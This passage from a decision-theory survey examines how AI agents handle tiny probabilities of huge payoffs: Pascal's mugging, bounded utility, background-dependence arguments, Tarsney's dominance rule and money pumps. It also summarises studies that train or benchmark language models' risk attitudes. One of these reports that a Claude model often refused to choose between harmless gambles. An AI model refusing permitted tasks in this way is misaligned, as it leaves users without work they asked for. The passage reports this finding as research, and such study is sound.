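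The researchers wrote 12 versions of a short first-person character description that included this utility function. A copy of each model with the description in its prompt acted as a teacher. The model itself answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's. The training questions came from a set of 960 and covered subjects such as personal finance and charity. They excluded two-option menus with numerical probabilities, so the main tests used an unfamiliar format. For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on questions in the test format.

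The four models came from the Qwen and Gemma families. When the researchers changed the format of the test, for instance by placing the decision inside a larger task, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time on average. With the comparison methods, the figure was between 46% and 57%. On the Gemma models, the comparison methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down favourable gambles in every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

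An agent with this target would refuse the stranger's offer. By the break-even formula for exponential utility, it would not pay $1 if the chance of winning were below about 1%, however large the prize. But exponential utility has no lower bound, so the agent would pay the dollar to avoid a 10^-20 chance of losing about $4,150.

Whether the trained models would do either of these things is a separate question. Dhoot and colleagues tested stakes they call astronomical, but a mugging also involves a tiny probability. In the sample question they print, a model with $70,000 in the bank chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses all $70,000 if whichever gamble it picks fails. The target agent takes the smaller prize. A model that had merely learned to pick the option with the lower chance of a loss would do the same, and success on such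 questions gives little evidence about how a model would act when the probability is 10^-20.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the attitudes to risk that models already had. The researchers looked for each model's *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment that it regards as just as good as a gamble. In the basic task, a model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers presented each choice 50 times, and also varied the wording, the order of the options, the kind of payoff and who or what would receive it.

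The gamble pays 10 tokens on average. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as perfectly risk-neutral. They found that newer models were more consistent because they were more likely to calculate expected values and choose the highest. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious and more sensitive to the subject of the decision, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

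These experiments can't establish that a habit of calculating expected values extends to the stranger's offer, where it would be worrying. All the gambles had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues say further work should study very low probabilities of extreme payoffs. An agent with bounded utility and a scale of 10^12 would also look perfectly risk-neutral in a gamble over 20 tokens, but it would refuse the offer in the running example.

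GPT-4.1's more cautious result is just as hard to extrapolate. A certainty equivalent of 7.57 fits an agent with exponential utility and a scale of about 20 tokens, which would refuse the running example at any promised payoff. It fits equally well with a Buchak agent whose risk function is about P^1.4, which would value a 10^-20 chance of 10^30 tokens at around 90 tokens and so would pay 1 token for it. To tell these agents apart, an experimenter would have to test much smaller probabilities at a fixed price, raising the promised payoff separately at each one. A model that stopped refusing once the payoff was large enough would be behaving like the Buchak agent. The experimenter would also need to offer some of the tickets free, because an agent that penalises variance would refuse those too.

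## Testing whether unaffected facts change the choice

The sixth requirement was that facts an agent cannot affect should not decide its choice. A designer can test a rule for this by adding the same *background* to every option and checking whether the ranking changes. The background is everything of value that the choice cannot affect, such as the lives of people in ancient Egypt or in a distant galaxy.

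Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit used this test in the 1980s against the view that a world is only as good as the average life in it. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because it depends partly on whether the child would be happier than the average person who has ever lived. That seems absurd, and a decision rule can have a similar fault even if it counts every life equally.

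### Backgrounds that are independent of the payoffs

The exponential utility function 1 − e^(−x/k) does well on this test. Let x be the total value in the world, and split it into the payoff X from the agent's choice and the background B. Suppose the two are independent, so that learning how one turned out would tell the agent nothing about the other. Writing E[…] for the average over all possibilities, the expected utility of an option is

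1 − E[e^(−(X + B)/k)] = 1 − E[e^(−X/k)] × E[e^(−B/k)].

The background appears only in the last factor, which is the same positive number for every option, so it can't change the ranking. In the running example with k = 10^12, E[e^(−X/k)] is 1 if the agent refuses and about 1 + 10^-12 if it pays, so the agent refuses because lower is better. If the world certainly contains another 10^14 units of value, both numbers shrink by a factor of e^100, so the agent still refuses.

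This function has no floor, though, so the agent gives in to threats. The two-sided function x/(k + |x|) has a floor, but it makes the agent's choices depend on how much value already exists, whether the total is positive or negative. With k = 10^12, if the total so far is below about −7 × 10^15 units, utility is so close to the floor that losing one more unit hardly matters, while winning would raise it almost to the ceiling. Such an agent might start paying the stranger after learning that people in the past suffered more than it had thought.

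*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that the conflict is general. An agent with the utility function −2^(−n), where n is the number of happy lives, would rather have one happy life for certain than an even chance of none or two. If a known background can't change the agent's preferences, this preference must still hold when one life is subtracted from every outcome, so the agent must also prefer zero for certain to an even chance of −1 or 1, where negative numbers stand for unhappy lives. Repeating the subtraction shows that each step down lowers utility by at least as much as the one before, so utility has no lower bound.

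Russell extends this reasoning to a theorem. One of its assumptions, which he calls Compensation, is that a large enough improvement in one part of the world can make up for losing all the value in another. For a designer who maximises the expected utility of total value, the result is that a rule cannot resist promises, resist threats and ignore a known background all at once, though it can do any two of these.

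### A distant galaxy that depends on the same event

The exponential function also fails when the background is correlated with the payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas designed a case that every timid rule fails. The table adds numbers to their case for an agent with the exponential function and k = 10^12. The agent can choose a large project or a small one. The event that would make the large project succeed would also fill a distant galaxy with people.

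| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 5 × 10^-13 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 3 × 10^25 lives | 0 | 0 |
| Small project | 0 | 3 × 10^13 lives | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 3 × 10^13 lives | 0 | 0 |
| Large project plus galaxy | 3 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^13 lives | 0 | 0 |
| Small project plus galaxy | 3 × 10^13 lives | 3 × 10^13 lives | 0 |

The large project creates a trillion times as many lives as the small one and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. If the galaxy is certain to be empty, the agent prefers the large project, as it should. With the galaxy included, the large project has an expected utility of 0.5 and the small one has about 0.5 + 4.5 × 10^-13, so the agent switches to the small one. Whenever the large project would succeed, the people in the galaxy have already brought utility close to its ceiling, so the extra lives add almost nothing.

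Every timid rule has a case like this, because by definition there is some payoff and some probability at which no increase in the payoff justifies lowering the probability by even a trillionth of its value. If the distant galaxy contains that payoff, the last two rows of the table offer that trade, and the rule need not rank the large project higher.

One argument for fanaticism has two main premises. The first is that a much higher probability of many more lives is better than a much lower probability of fewer. The second, which Russell calls Separability, is that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. Together they rule out timidity, so by the trilemma a transitive rule must be fanatical.

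### Why Separability cannot hold in general

Russell accepts that the argument is valid but uses *stochastic dominance* to argue that its premises cannot all be true. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every payoff level and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, even though the second ticket pays more on heads. Hardly any decision theorist would permit choosing a dominated option.

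Wilkinson gives a simple version of the objection in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Suppose an agent can choose one of two tickets for a St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The heads ticket lets the agent play if a fair coin lands heads, and the tails ticket if it lands tails. The tickets are equally good, since they offer the same prizes at the same probabilities. Now suppose that if the coin lands heads, a distant galaxy will also receive whatever the game pays. The table shows how likely each total is.

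| Total value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket plus galaxy | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Tails ticket plus galaxy | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

With the galaxy included, the tails ticket is better by stochastic dominance, because it replaces a half chance of nothing with a half chance of 2 units. Adding the same background to two equally good options makes one better than the other, which contradicts Separability. Russell credits the underlying result to Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) and its application to population ethics to Goodsell (2021).

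A fanatical rule can't reject the game, because under such a rule someone can always construct a gamble that is better than any of its own prizes. Stochastic dominance and Separability together therefore rule out fanaticism, but when combined with transitivity they also imply it. We must give up at least one of these principles, and both Russell and Wilkinson would give up Separability in its general form.

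This only partly answers the objection to timid rules. Beckstead and Thomas object to the dramatic violations of Separability that timidity causes, but say modest ones may be acceptable. Russell answers that if distant galaxies sometimes matter to what is best, people should trust their intuitions about such cases less. He also considers limiting Separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. The limited principle is consistent with dominance and still leads to fanaticism, but he can't see why anyone should believe it without believing the general one. Wilkinson adds that the limited principle would let today's choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game.

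A designer can keep Separability by giving up Compensation instead. Russell describes an agent that adds together two bounded utility functions, one for nearby value and one for distant value. In the galaxy case, the distant function adds the same amount to both projects, so the agent chooses the large one. The designer can also set a lower bound on nearby utility without making distant facts relevant. But where people live then affects the agent's choices. If both functions are exponential with k = 10^12, the agent prefers a trillion lives in each region, with a total utility of 1.26, to any number of lives in just one, where utility can't exceed 1. The designer also has to decide where the nearby region ends, and value that already exists inside it can still affect the choice.

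### The Egyptology and Indology arguments

Wilkinson has another argument that does not rely on correlation. He first gave a version of it in *In defence of fanaticism*, and in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* he restates it with a weaker form of Separability, in these steps:

1. If one option stochastically dominates another, it is better.
2. Adding a background that is independent of both options does not change which is better.
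3. For any sure payoff x and any probability p above zero, there are a payoff y and an independent background such that a chance p of y, plus the background, stochastically dominates x plus the background.
4. Therefore a chance p of y is better than x for certain, which is fanaticism.

The third step is surprising. In the running example, paying 1 unit can bring the total value below a given level only if refusing would have left it less than 1 unit above that level. Winning lifts the total past that level from anywhere up to 10^30 units below. If the background is so uncertain that the total is at least 10^20 times less likely to fall within any one-unit interval than below it, the tiny chance of winning raises the probability of reaching the level by more than the payment lowers it. When this holds at every level, paying dominates refusing.

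A Laplace distribution, whose probability falls off exponentially on both sides of a central peak, is a suitable background. Its *scale* is the distance over which the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7. Wilkinson reports that a scale of x/p, or 10^20 units in the running example, is enough. A Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, also works.

An agent that rejects fanaticism but respects dominance must therefore refuse the stranger if it knows what happened in ancient Egypt, and may have to pay him if it is uncertain enough about those events. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology objection. He finds the result absurd, but considers the objection less severe than the one to valuing average lives, because the choice depends only on what the agent is unsure of.

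Wilkinson's Indology objection concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less about than Egypt. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about that civilisation makes the long shot dominant. The agent could spend years on research and learn exactly how much value existed there. Adding a known amount of value to both options does not change its ranking, so whatever it learned, it would conclude that the long shot was no better than the sure payoff. Yet until it does the research, it must regard the long shot as better. Wilkinson thinks it should skip the research and adopt the conclusion it knows it would reach.

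Russell calls the principle behind this reasoning Negative Reflection, which says that if one option would not be better than another given any answer to a question, it is not better now. A fanatical agent also breaks this principle, since it would trade any prize from a St Petersburg-style game for an unplayed game with slightly worse prizes, even though the game it has just played was better by dominance. The Indology objection therefore can't favour fanaticism over its rivals. Russell notes that an agent with bounded utility satisfies both Negative Reflection and dominance, which counts in its favour.

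The Egyptology argument still holds if the principle about independent backgrounds is true. Wilkinson looks for a defence of this principle that does not also support the general form of Separability. He cannot rely on the claim that correlation changes an option's risk, because his premises require near-total neutrality about risk. He also cannot use the principle that an option is better if it would be better on every possible answer, because fanatical agents violate that too.

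He settles on a narrower principle. If every possible background leaves the agent with the same pair of options, with a constant added to all the payoffs, then the agent should rank them as it would rank that pair on its own. This is attractive because the differences between the outcomes never change. But together with the argument's other premises, it implies that the agent should choose the option with the higher expected value in almost any pair. An agent that would rather save 10 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 21 therefore has to reject one of the premises, even if its preference has nothing to do with Pascal's mugging.

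The exponential function seemed to satisfy the second premise, yet it isn't fanatical. The explanation is that the calculation works only if the factor E[e^(−B/k)] is finite. For a Laplace background, that requires a scale below k. The running example becomes dominant at a scale of 10^20, far above k = 10^12, and there both paying and refusing have an expected utility of minus infinity. More generally, if this agent would refuse an offer however large the promised payoff, any Laplace background wide enough to make the offer dominant is too wide for the agent to rank the options at all. If the designer told the agent to fall back on dominance in such cases, it would pay.

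The problem disappears if the background has a worst possible value. Refusing then guarantees at least that value, while paying could leave the agent with less, so paying can't dominate. Difference-making discounting avoids the dependence on the background because it subtracts the background before evaluating the options. An agent who follows it refuses the stranger however uncertain they are about Egypt, but when the background's possible values are spread widely enough, refusing is a dominated option.

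### Rescue cases without a background

Someone could simply accept that distant facts sometimes matter. Kowalczyk offers his argument from the two islands as more compelling than the appeals to distant space and time, and it involves no background at all. It has four premises:

- In a rescue, an option is better if it gives every affected person a higher probability of survival.
- Saving some number of people is as good as saving the same number of others.
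- Two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state of the world.
- The ranking of options is transitive.

Even a very cautious view can satisfy all four. Kowalczyk describes one that ranks options first by the worst level of well-being anyone might have, and then by how many people are expected to be at that level. In one-person cases, this view recommends giving up any amount of expected well-being to make the worst outcome slightly better. He also argues that the conclusion holds for someone who has no precise probability of reaching the large island, as long as every probability they consider reasonable is above some fixed positive number.

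A rule that applies a ceiling to the total number of lives saved must deny the first premise. It also violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which the premise resembles. This is hard to defend to the people on the islands, who would all choose differently.

However, Kowalczyk's premises contradict each other when infinitely many people are involved. Suppose an endless row of people is in danger, and there are two ways to help. The first plan saves only the first person with probability 1/3, only the first two with probability 2/9, only the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. The second saves only the second person with probability 1/3, only the third and fourth with probability 2/9, only the next four with probability 4/27, and so on. Both plans therefore save the same numbers of people with the same probabilities. But the first person is certain to survive under the first plan and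 certain to die under the second, and everybody else is twice as likely to survive under the first. The first premise therefore makes the first plan better, while the others make the two plans equally good.

Kowalczyk replies that one of the premises must apply only to finite cases, but that there may be no fact about which one. He compares this to Galileo's puzzle about whether there are as many square numbers as whole numbers. Matching each number with its square suggests there are, but the squares are only some of the whole numbers, which suggests there are not. Both ways of comparing work for finite collections, and mathematicians can extend either to infinite ones. If fanaticism about rescues is true whichever premise we restrict, the choice does not matter. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens his advantage over Wilkinson, who also has to restrict an appealing principle to avoid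 a contradiction.

### Requiring only that the agent avoid dominated options

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, bases a decision rule on the effect of background uncertainty. The rule permits any option that no available alternative stochastically dominates. Without background uncertainty, the rule is far too lenient, since it would allow an agent to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. But if the agent cares about the total value in the world and is unsure how much there is, the rule becomes much more demanding.

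Tarsney's numerical example assumes little uncertainty. The background follows a Laplace distribution, and the agent is 95% sure that it lies within 500 lives of the centre, which makes the scale about 167 lives. The agent can do nothing or take a gamble that has a 50% chance of losing one life and a probability p of saving some larger number. The table shows how high p must be for the gamble to be better in expectation, and how high it must be for the rule to require it. The last row extends his calculation to a prize as large as the one in the running example.

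| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Better in expectation above | Required by dominance above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | about 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | about 0.0030 |
| 10^30 | 5 × 10^-31 | about 0.0030 |

For the modest gamble, dominance is nearly as strict as expected value. For the second, the agent may refuse until the probability is about 12 times as high as expected value would require. Beyond that, raising the prize makes almost no difference. Tarsney proves that there is always a probability below which no payoff can make a long shot dominant. For an offer with a certain loss of 1 unit, that probability is roughly 1 divided by the scale of the background. With a scale of 167, it is about 0.006, so the agent may refuse the running example whatever the stranger promises.

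Ordinary precautions need a wider background before they become dominant. The smoke alarm costs 1 unit and removes a one-in-10,000 risk of losing 20,000. With a Laplace background, buying it dominates not buying it once the scale passes about 12,550 units, while paying the stranger becomes dominant at a scale of 10^20. Between those scales, Tarsney's rule requires the agent to buy the alarm and leaves the stranger's offer optional.

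But the designer can't choose the scale, since it depends on what the agent believes about the universe. Tarsney suggests that 10^9 lives is a conservative figure for someone who cares about all value. He cites estimates of between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies in the observable universe, and the whole universe is much larger. Suppose an agent thinks there are a trillion galaxies and can't tell whether they typically contain a hundred million happy lives or as many miserable ones. Its uncertainty then covers about 10^20 lives either way, and it may have to accept the offer in the running example. Tarsney would say this shows what such an agent ought to do, because the case for dominance is stronger than any intuition about muggers, but a designer who required the agent to refuse would consider it a failure.

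The rule can also require too little. If the background has a worst possible value, dominance never requires an agent to give up a safe option for a gamble that might leave it worse off, even when the odds are excellent. Tarsney answers that if an agent gives any credence to a distribution with large tails, its overall distribution will have large tails too. This is a good answer for an agent that cares about the whole universe, but less so for one that manages a household's savings, which can't fall below zero if nobody will lend to the household. Tarsney also leaves open how to apply the rule if the universe is infinite.

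The rule also violates the sixth requirement, by design. Uncertainty about Egypt can oblige the agent to take a gamble, and a thorough enough historian could remove that obligation. The agent would then know that, whatever the historian found, it would not regard the gamble as better. Wilkinson judged this pattern irrational.

Russell's discussion suggests that this is less damaging for a rule that leaves many options unranked. Suppose neither a hike nor a theatre show is better than the other, and adding a free sticker to one doesn't make it better. A fair coin will decide between them. Under the first plan, you take the hike with a sticker on heads and see the show on tails. Under the second, you see the show on heads and take the hike without a sticker on tails. By dominance, the first plan is better, since both give an even chance of the hike and the show, but only the first might include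 a sticker. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the first plan's outcome is not better than the second's. Anyone who accepts that some options are incomparable therefore already has a reason to doubt the principle behind Wilkinson's complaint.

### Whether permission to refuse is enough

Russell describes Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism as half-hearted, because the rule doesn't rank the mugger's offer below keeping the money. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney calls this middle position permissivism. It denies that rationality requires fanaticism, but it also rejects anti-fanaticism, the claim that rationality sometimes requires an agent to prefer a sure payoff to a long shot, however large the prize. One version allows an agent to have either preference, while another allows it to have no preference between the options.

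His case against anti-fanaticism rests on the earlier choices in which an agent can only slightly change the probability of a payoff that might arrive anyway. Suppose an agent can either gain 1 unit for certain or take a two-in-a-million chance of gaining a million units. Someone who finds it fanatical to take the chance should presumably also find it fanatical to give up 1 unit to raise the probability of gaining a million from 0.499999 to 0.500001. An agent with bounded utility, like one who discounts tails, can refuse the first trade and still accept the second.

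A rule that always refuses in both kinds of case ranks options in a circle, as the earlier series of a thousand trades illustrated. Tarsney can turn his proof of this into an argument for a weak form of fanaticism, but only by assuming that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it can rank every pair of options. He considers these assumptions much more contentious, so he recommends incomplete preferences to people who dislike fanaticism.

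A designer who adopts this view still has to add a rule that settles the choice. The simplest is a default that the agent keeps its money unless paying stochastically dominates refusing. With a Laplace background whose scale is between 12,550 and 10^20 units, an agent following this default buys the smoke alarm and refuses the offer in the running example at any promised payoff. It also ignores equally improbable threats, which an agent using the exponential function can't do. A designer could keep the background narrow by having the agent care only about a limited part of the world, such as one client's finances, so that its uncertainty about other galaxies no longer counts.

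The default only works when one option amounts to refusing. If the agent has to divide a budget between malaria nets and research with a slim chance of preventing a catastrophe, it may find that neither option dominates and neither counts as keeping the money, so it needs another way to choose. If the designer supplies a bounded utility function, the agent ranks the undominated options by bounded utility. An agent with the two-sided function could then again move its budget from one project to the other because of what it learned about ancient Egypt.

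## Testing against repeated offers and an opponent who adapts

An opponent can take an agent's money in three ways. It can get the agent to overpay once, as a face-value maximiser does when it accepts the running example. It can get the agent to accept a series of offers that together leave the agent worse off whatever happens, which philosophers call a money pump if the offers are trades and a Dutch book if they are bets. Or, if it knows the agent's decision rule, it can tailor each offer to that rule. Overpaying once isn't inconsistent, because the agent thought the chance was worth the price. A guaranteed loss is harder to defend, because declining would have been better by the agent's own standards.

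### Swapping one St Petersburg game for another

A fanatical agent can be led into a sure loss, as well as into overpaying. Barrett gives an example from Russell and Isaacs. Minus is the usual St Petersburg game, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 units and so on. Plus is played with a separate coin, and each of its prizes is one unit higher. An agent that takes payoffs at face value has a ticket for Minus, and an exploiter offers to swap it for a ticket for Plus for a fee of half a unit. The agent pays, because Plus is better by a full unit. The exploiter then plays out Plus, which pays, say, 9 units. An unplayed Minus is worth more to the agent than any finite sum, so it hands over the 9 units and another 1,000 to get Minus back. It now has the ticket it started with and is 1,000.5 units poorer. The exploiter could have asked for any amount instead of 1,000, and the trick works whatever Plus pays.

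Beckstead and Thomas point to a version David Chalmers published in 2002, in which two envelopes each contain the winnings from a St Petersburg game. Whatever sum the agent finds in one envelope, it would rather have the other.

An agent that looks ahead would foresee the second trade and keep Minus. But the exploiter can adapt by starting with an agent that already owns Plus. He announces that tomorrow, once the result is known, he will offer it a fresh Minus in return for its winnings plus 1,000 units. Today he offers to swap its Plus for Minus for a fee of 500 units. The agent knows that it would accept tomorrow's offer, so it pays the 500 units to exchange the better game for the worse one.

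Vann McGee argued in 1999 that utility must be bounded because an agent with unbounded utility is open to a Dutch book. The bets below, which depend on which flip of a fair coin first lands heads, show how this can happen.

| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit if it is flip 1 | 3 units if it is flip 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 units if it is flip 2 | 9 units if it is flip 3 | 1/8 |
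| 3 | 10 units if it is flip 3 | 21 units if it is flip 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 22 units if it is flip 4 | 45 units if it is flip 5 | 1/32 |

The series of bets never ends, and a face-value maximiser accepts every one. It has a net loss of exactly 1 unit whenever the first heads comes. If that happens on flip 3, for example, it wins 9 units and loses 10. An agent with bounded utility avoids this loss because it eventually reaches a bet that no prize could make attractive.

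In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne replied that Dutch books prove nothing when they need infinitely many decisions. An agent that can bind itself in advance can resolve to stop after some number of bets, while one that can't may lose for certain even though each of its choices was rational. This is a fair defence of the agent's rationality, and nobody can offer infinitely many bets one after another. But if the agent stops after 66 bets, bets that each looked favourable add up to a long shot much like the stranger's, in which it will almost certainly lose 1 unit and has a probability of about 7 × 10^-21 of winning about 2 × 10^20.

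### Small risks that accumulate

Agents that ignore small probabilities put a modest price on the St Petersburg game, so they don't fall for the swap. Repetition can hurt them in another way. In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs objected to Smith's proposal that an agent may treat improbable outcomes as impossible. In Baker's summary, if a terrible lottery has a tiny probability of doom and otherwise pays a penny, such an agent treats it as a certain penny.

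One penny at those odds may do no harm. But suppose the agent ignores probabilities below one in a million, and each penny comes with a risk of doom of 5 in 10 million. If it accepts two million times, the probability that it escapes is

(1 − 5 × 10^-7)^2,000,000 ≈ e^-1 ≈ 0.37.

The agent has accepted a 0.63 probability of doom for $20,000 without ever counting the risk. Lowering the threshold only makes the risk build up more slowly. With a threshold of 10^-16 and a risk half that size, the agent would need 2 × 10^16 acceptances to reach the same probability. At one acceptance a second, that would take over 600 million years, but a program trading a billion times a second would take less than eight months.

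As Kosonen reports, Smith and Monton answer that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Two million pennies then carry a combined risk of 0.63, which no threshold excludes. This works here, but the agent must know roughly how many such choices it will face, and an opponent can exploit the policy. Suppose 20,000 strangers with independent stories each make the offer in the running example. The probability that at least one of them pays out 10^30 units is 2 × 10^-16. A tail discounter with a threshold of 10^-16 refuses each offer if it considers them separately, but pays all 20,000 strangers if it considers them together, because the combined probability exceeds the threshold.

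### Kosonen's money pump

In her thesis and a 2024 article, Kosonen describes a money pump that needs only finite prizes and two offers. It exploits violations of Independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Under Independence, if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, provided the agent gets the same thing otherwise. Ignoring small probabilities violates this axiom because mixing in a chance of something else can push one probability below the threshold for being ignored while leaving another above it.

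For example, take a tail discounter with a threshold of one in a million. It holds a ticket that pays a billion units if a certain event happens, which has a probability of 1.5 in a million. The exploiter has announced that, if the event happens, he will offer to exchange the billion for a fair coin toss that pays ten billion on heads. The pump then works as follows:

1. The exploiter offers, for 100 units, to replace the ticket with an identical one that comes without the later offer.
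2. The agent considers what it would do if it refused and the event happened. A half chance of ten billion is worth five billion, so it would take the coin toss.
3. Refusing now therefore amounts to holding a 0.75-in-a-million chance of ten billion. That is below the threshold and counts for nothing.
4. The replacement ticket still pays with a probability of 1.5 in a million. The cut removes one millionth, and the remaining half a millionth is worth 500 units.
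5. The agent pays the 100 units.

The agent has bought a copy of its own ticket, which it could have kept for nothing by declining both offers. The exploiter can charge more if the prizes are larger. He can't profit by first giving the agent a ticket he intends to honor, though, since the ticket would cost him 1,500 units on average and the agent would pay at most 500 to protect it. The pump is profitable only if the agent already holds such a ticket or the exploiter never intends to pay out.

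### Attempts to escape the pump

The agent could stop looking ahead and judge each offer only by what it seems to give now. It would then decline the first offer and keep its 100 units. But Kosonen shows that the exploiter can reverse the trades. The exploiter finds an agent that already holds the 0.75-in-a-million chance of ten billion and offers to swap it for the billion-unit ticket, for a fee of 100 units. The agent accepts because it treats its own ticket as worthless. If the event happens, the exploiter charges another 100 to exchange the billion for the coin toss. The agent is then back where its original ticket would have put it, except that it has paid 200 units. Looking ahead protects the agent from this version but exposes it to the original one.

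An agent that doesn't look ahead will also accept a small probability if it is split across successive trades. With a threshold of 10^-16, the agent gives up 1 unit for a 10^-10 chance of a ticket worth 10^12 units. If it wins, it trades the ticket for a 10^-10 chance of 10^30 units. Both probabilities are well above the threshold, but together the trades give the agent a 10^-20 chance of 10^30 units in exchange for 1 unit, as in the running example.

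The agent could instead make a plan at the start and keep to it. This seems reasonable in the original pump, where the agent would plan to keep the billion and decline the coin toss, but Kosonen applies the same policy to losses. Suppose an event with a probability of 2 in a million would expose the agent to a 49% risk of catastrophe, with a penny otherwise. If the event doesn't happen, the agent gets a penny anyway. If it does, someone will offer to let the agent leave with nothing before facing the risk. At the start, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.98 in a million, which is below the threshold, so the best plan is to refuse the offer for the sake of the penny. If the event then happens, an agent that keeps to its plan takes a 49% risk of catastrophe for a penny, however bad the catastrophe is.

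Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory could recommend this. Her objection applies even if nobody makes money from the agent, because an agent without the habit of keeping to plans would still lock in the refusal at the start if it could. Evaluating the whole series as one choice also selects the plan that looks best beforehand, which the agent must then carry out.

She also considers narrower policies. One forbids any choice that leads the agent to pay for what it could have kept for free. The exploiter responds by offering something the agent doesn't own at two prices and attaching an unwelcome later offer to the lower one, so the agent pays the higher price. A policy of never paying more than necessary for the same thing prevents that, but it doesn't apply if the exploiter sells a ticket with very slightly better odds, since this is no longer the same thing.

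A defender might say that the agent never had the option of keeping its ticket for free, because it was bound to take the coin toss later. Kosonen answers that the option was unavailable only because of the agent's preferences, which are what the pump is meant to criticise.

### Barrett's reply

Barrett accepts that discounting leads to money pumps and gives an example that catches an agent who doesn't look ahead. It uses a threshold of 0.05 and two boxes:

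| | Probability 0.05 | Probability 0.05 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

Before it learns whether the last column applies, the agent ignores the million and values Risky at $20, so it pays a fee to have Safe instead. If it then learns that the last column applies, Risky is better by $10. If the column doesn't apply, Risky has an even chance of paying a million, and that probability is far above the threshold. Either way, the agent pays again to swap Safe for Risky, which it could have taken for free at the start.

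Barrett replies that fanatics lose even more through the St Petersburg swap, and that if an agent can avoid all such losses by keeping to a plan, discounting does no worse than fanaticism. In practice, though, the money pumps against discounting are easier to run, because they need two boxes and some finite prizes, while the pump against fanatics needs a game with no largest prize.

### What an opponent can change

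An opponent who knows the rule can change the size and credibility of his promise, the number of offers he makes and how he divides them up. He can also threaten instead of promising. The table shows the most he can extract with each change, where p is the small probability the agent gives his story and "all" means everything the agent owns.

| Rule | Larger promise | More credible story | More offers | Division into parts | Threat |
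|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff at face value | all | all | all | nothing extra | all |
| Probability that falls fast enough as the stakes grow | nothing extra | more as the evidence improves, without limit | the sum over independent stories | nothing extra | same as for promises |
| Bounded utility with a ceiling and a floor, scale k | p × k | p × k | k × the sum of the probabilities | nothing extra | p × k |
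| Tail discounting, threshold ε | nothing below ε, all above | all once p passes ε | all if the agent judges offers together and they pass ε | all if each stage is above ε and the agent does not look ahead | nothing below ε, all above |
| Buchak's rule with squared probabilities and unbounded utility | all | all | all | all | all |
| Variance penalty, weight L | p/(4L) | p/(4L) | all, by giving a free ticket and charging to remove it | all, in the same way | all |
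| Keeping the money unless paying dominates, Laplace background of scale s | p × s | p × s | s × the sum of the probabilities | nothing extra | p × s |

Bounded utility does well because no single change removes the limit. With k = 10^12, extracting 1 unit would take a hundred million strangers, each with an independent story as improbable as the one in the running example. The same stranger gains little by returning, because his first promise, if honest, has already brought the agent close to the ceiling on utility. The agent is still vulnerable to an opponent who can make his story more credible.

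The opponent's best move against tail discounting is to find the probability threshold and make an offer just above it. He can easily find it by offering tickets for honest lotteries with enormous prizes and seeing which ones the agent buys. If he knows only that the threshold lies between 10^-20 and 1, five offers are enough to locate it to within a factor of about four.

Kosonen's Continuity Money Pump shows how much the agent will pay to cross the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^-16 and the agent holds a ticket with a 10^-16 chance of winning 10^40 units, which it values at nothing. It values a ticket with a 1.01 × 10^-16 chance of the same prize at 10^22 units, because it counts only the 10^-18 of probability above the threshold. The agent would pay up to that amount to exchange tickets, while the exploiter's chance of having to pay out the prize rises by only 10^-18. Kosonen finds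 this less worrying than the pump against Independence, because here the agent at least gets something in return for its payment.

### Whether paying invites more offers

Paying one swindler attracts others, which usually gives people a practical reason to refuse. This reason doesn't apply to a fanatical agent. In the running example, each offer has an expected gain of almost ten billion units, so the agent benefits, by its own standards, from a reputation for paying.

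Kosonen illustrates this in the dialogue Pascal's Hell. Satan offers to flip a heavily biased coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly for fifty years, and then he will return with the same offer. He can make 20 million offers before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. The probability that any of them succeeds is one in Graham's number, an integer far too large to write out, but success would create a million times that many happy planets. Pascal accepts, loses, and invites Satan to come back. Kosonen uses the story to argue against the claim that maximising expected utility is the best policy in the long run. In this case, always refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better, even over a billion years.

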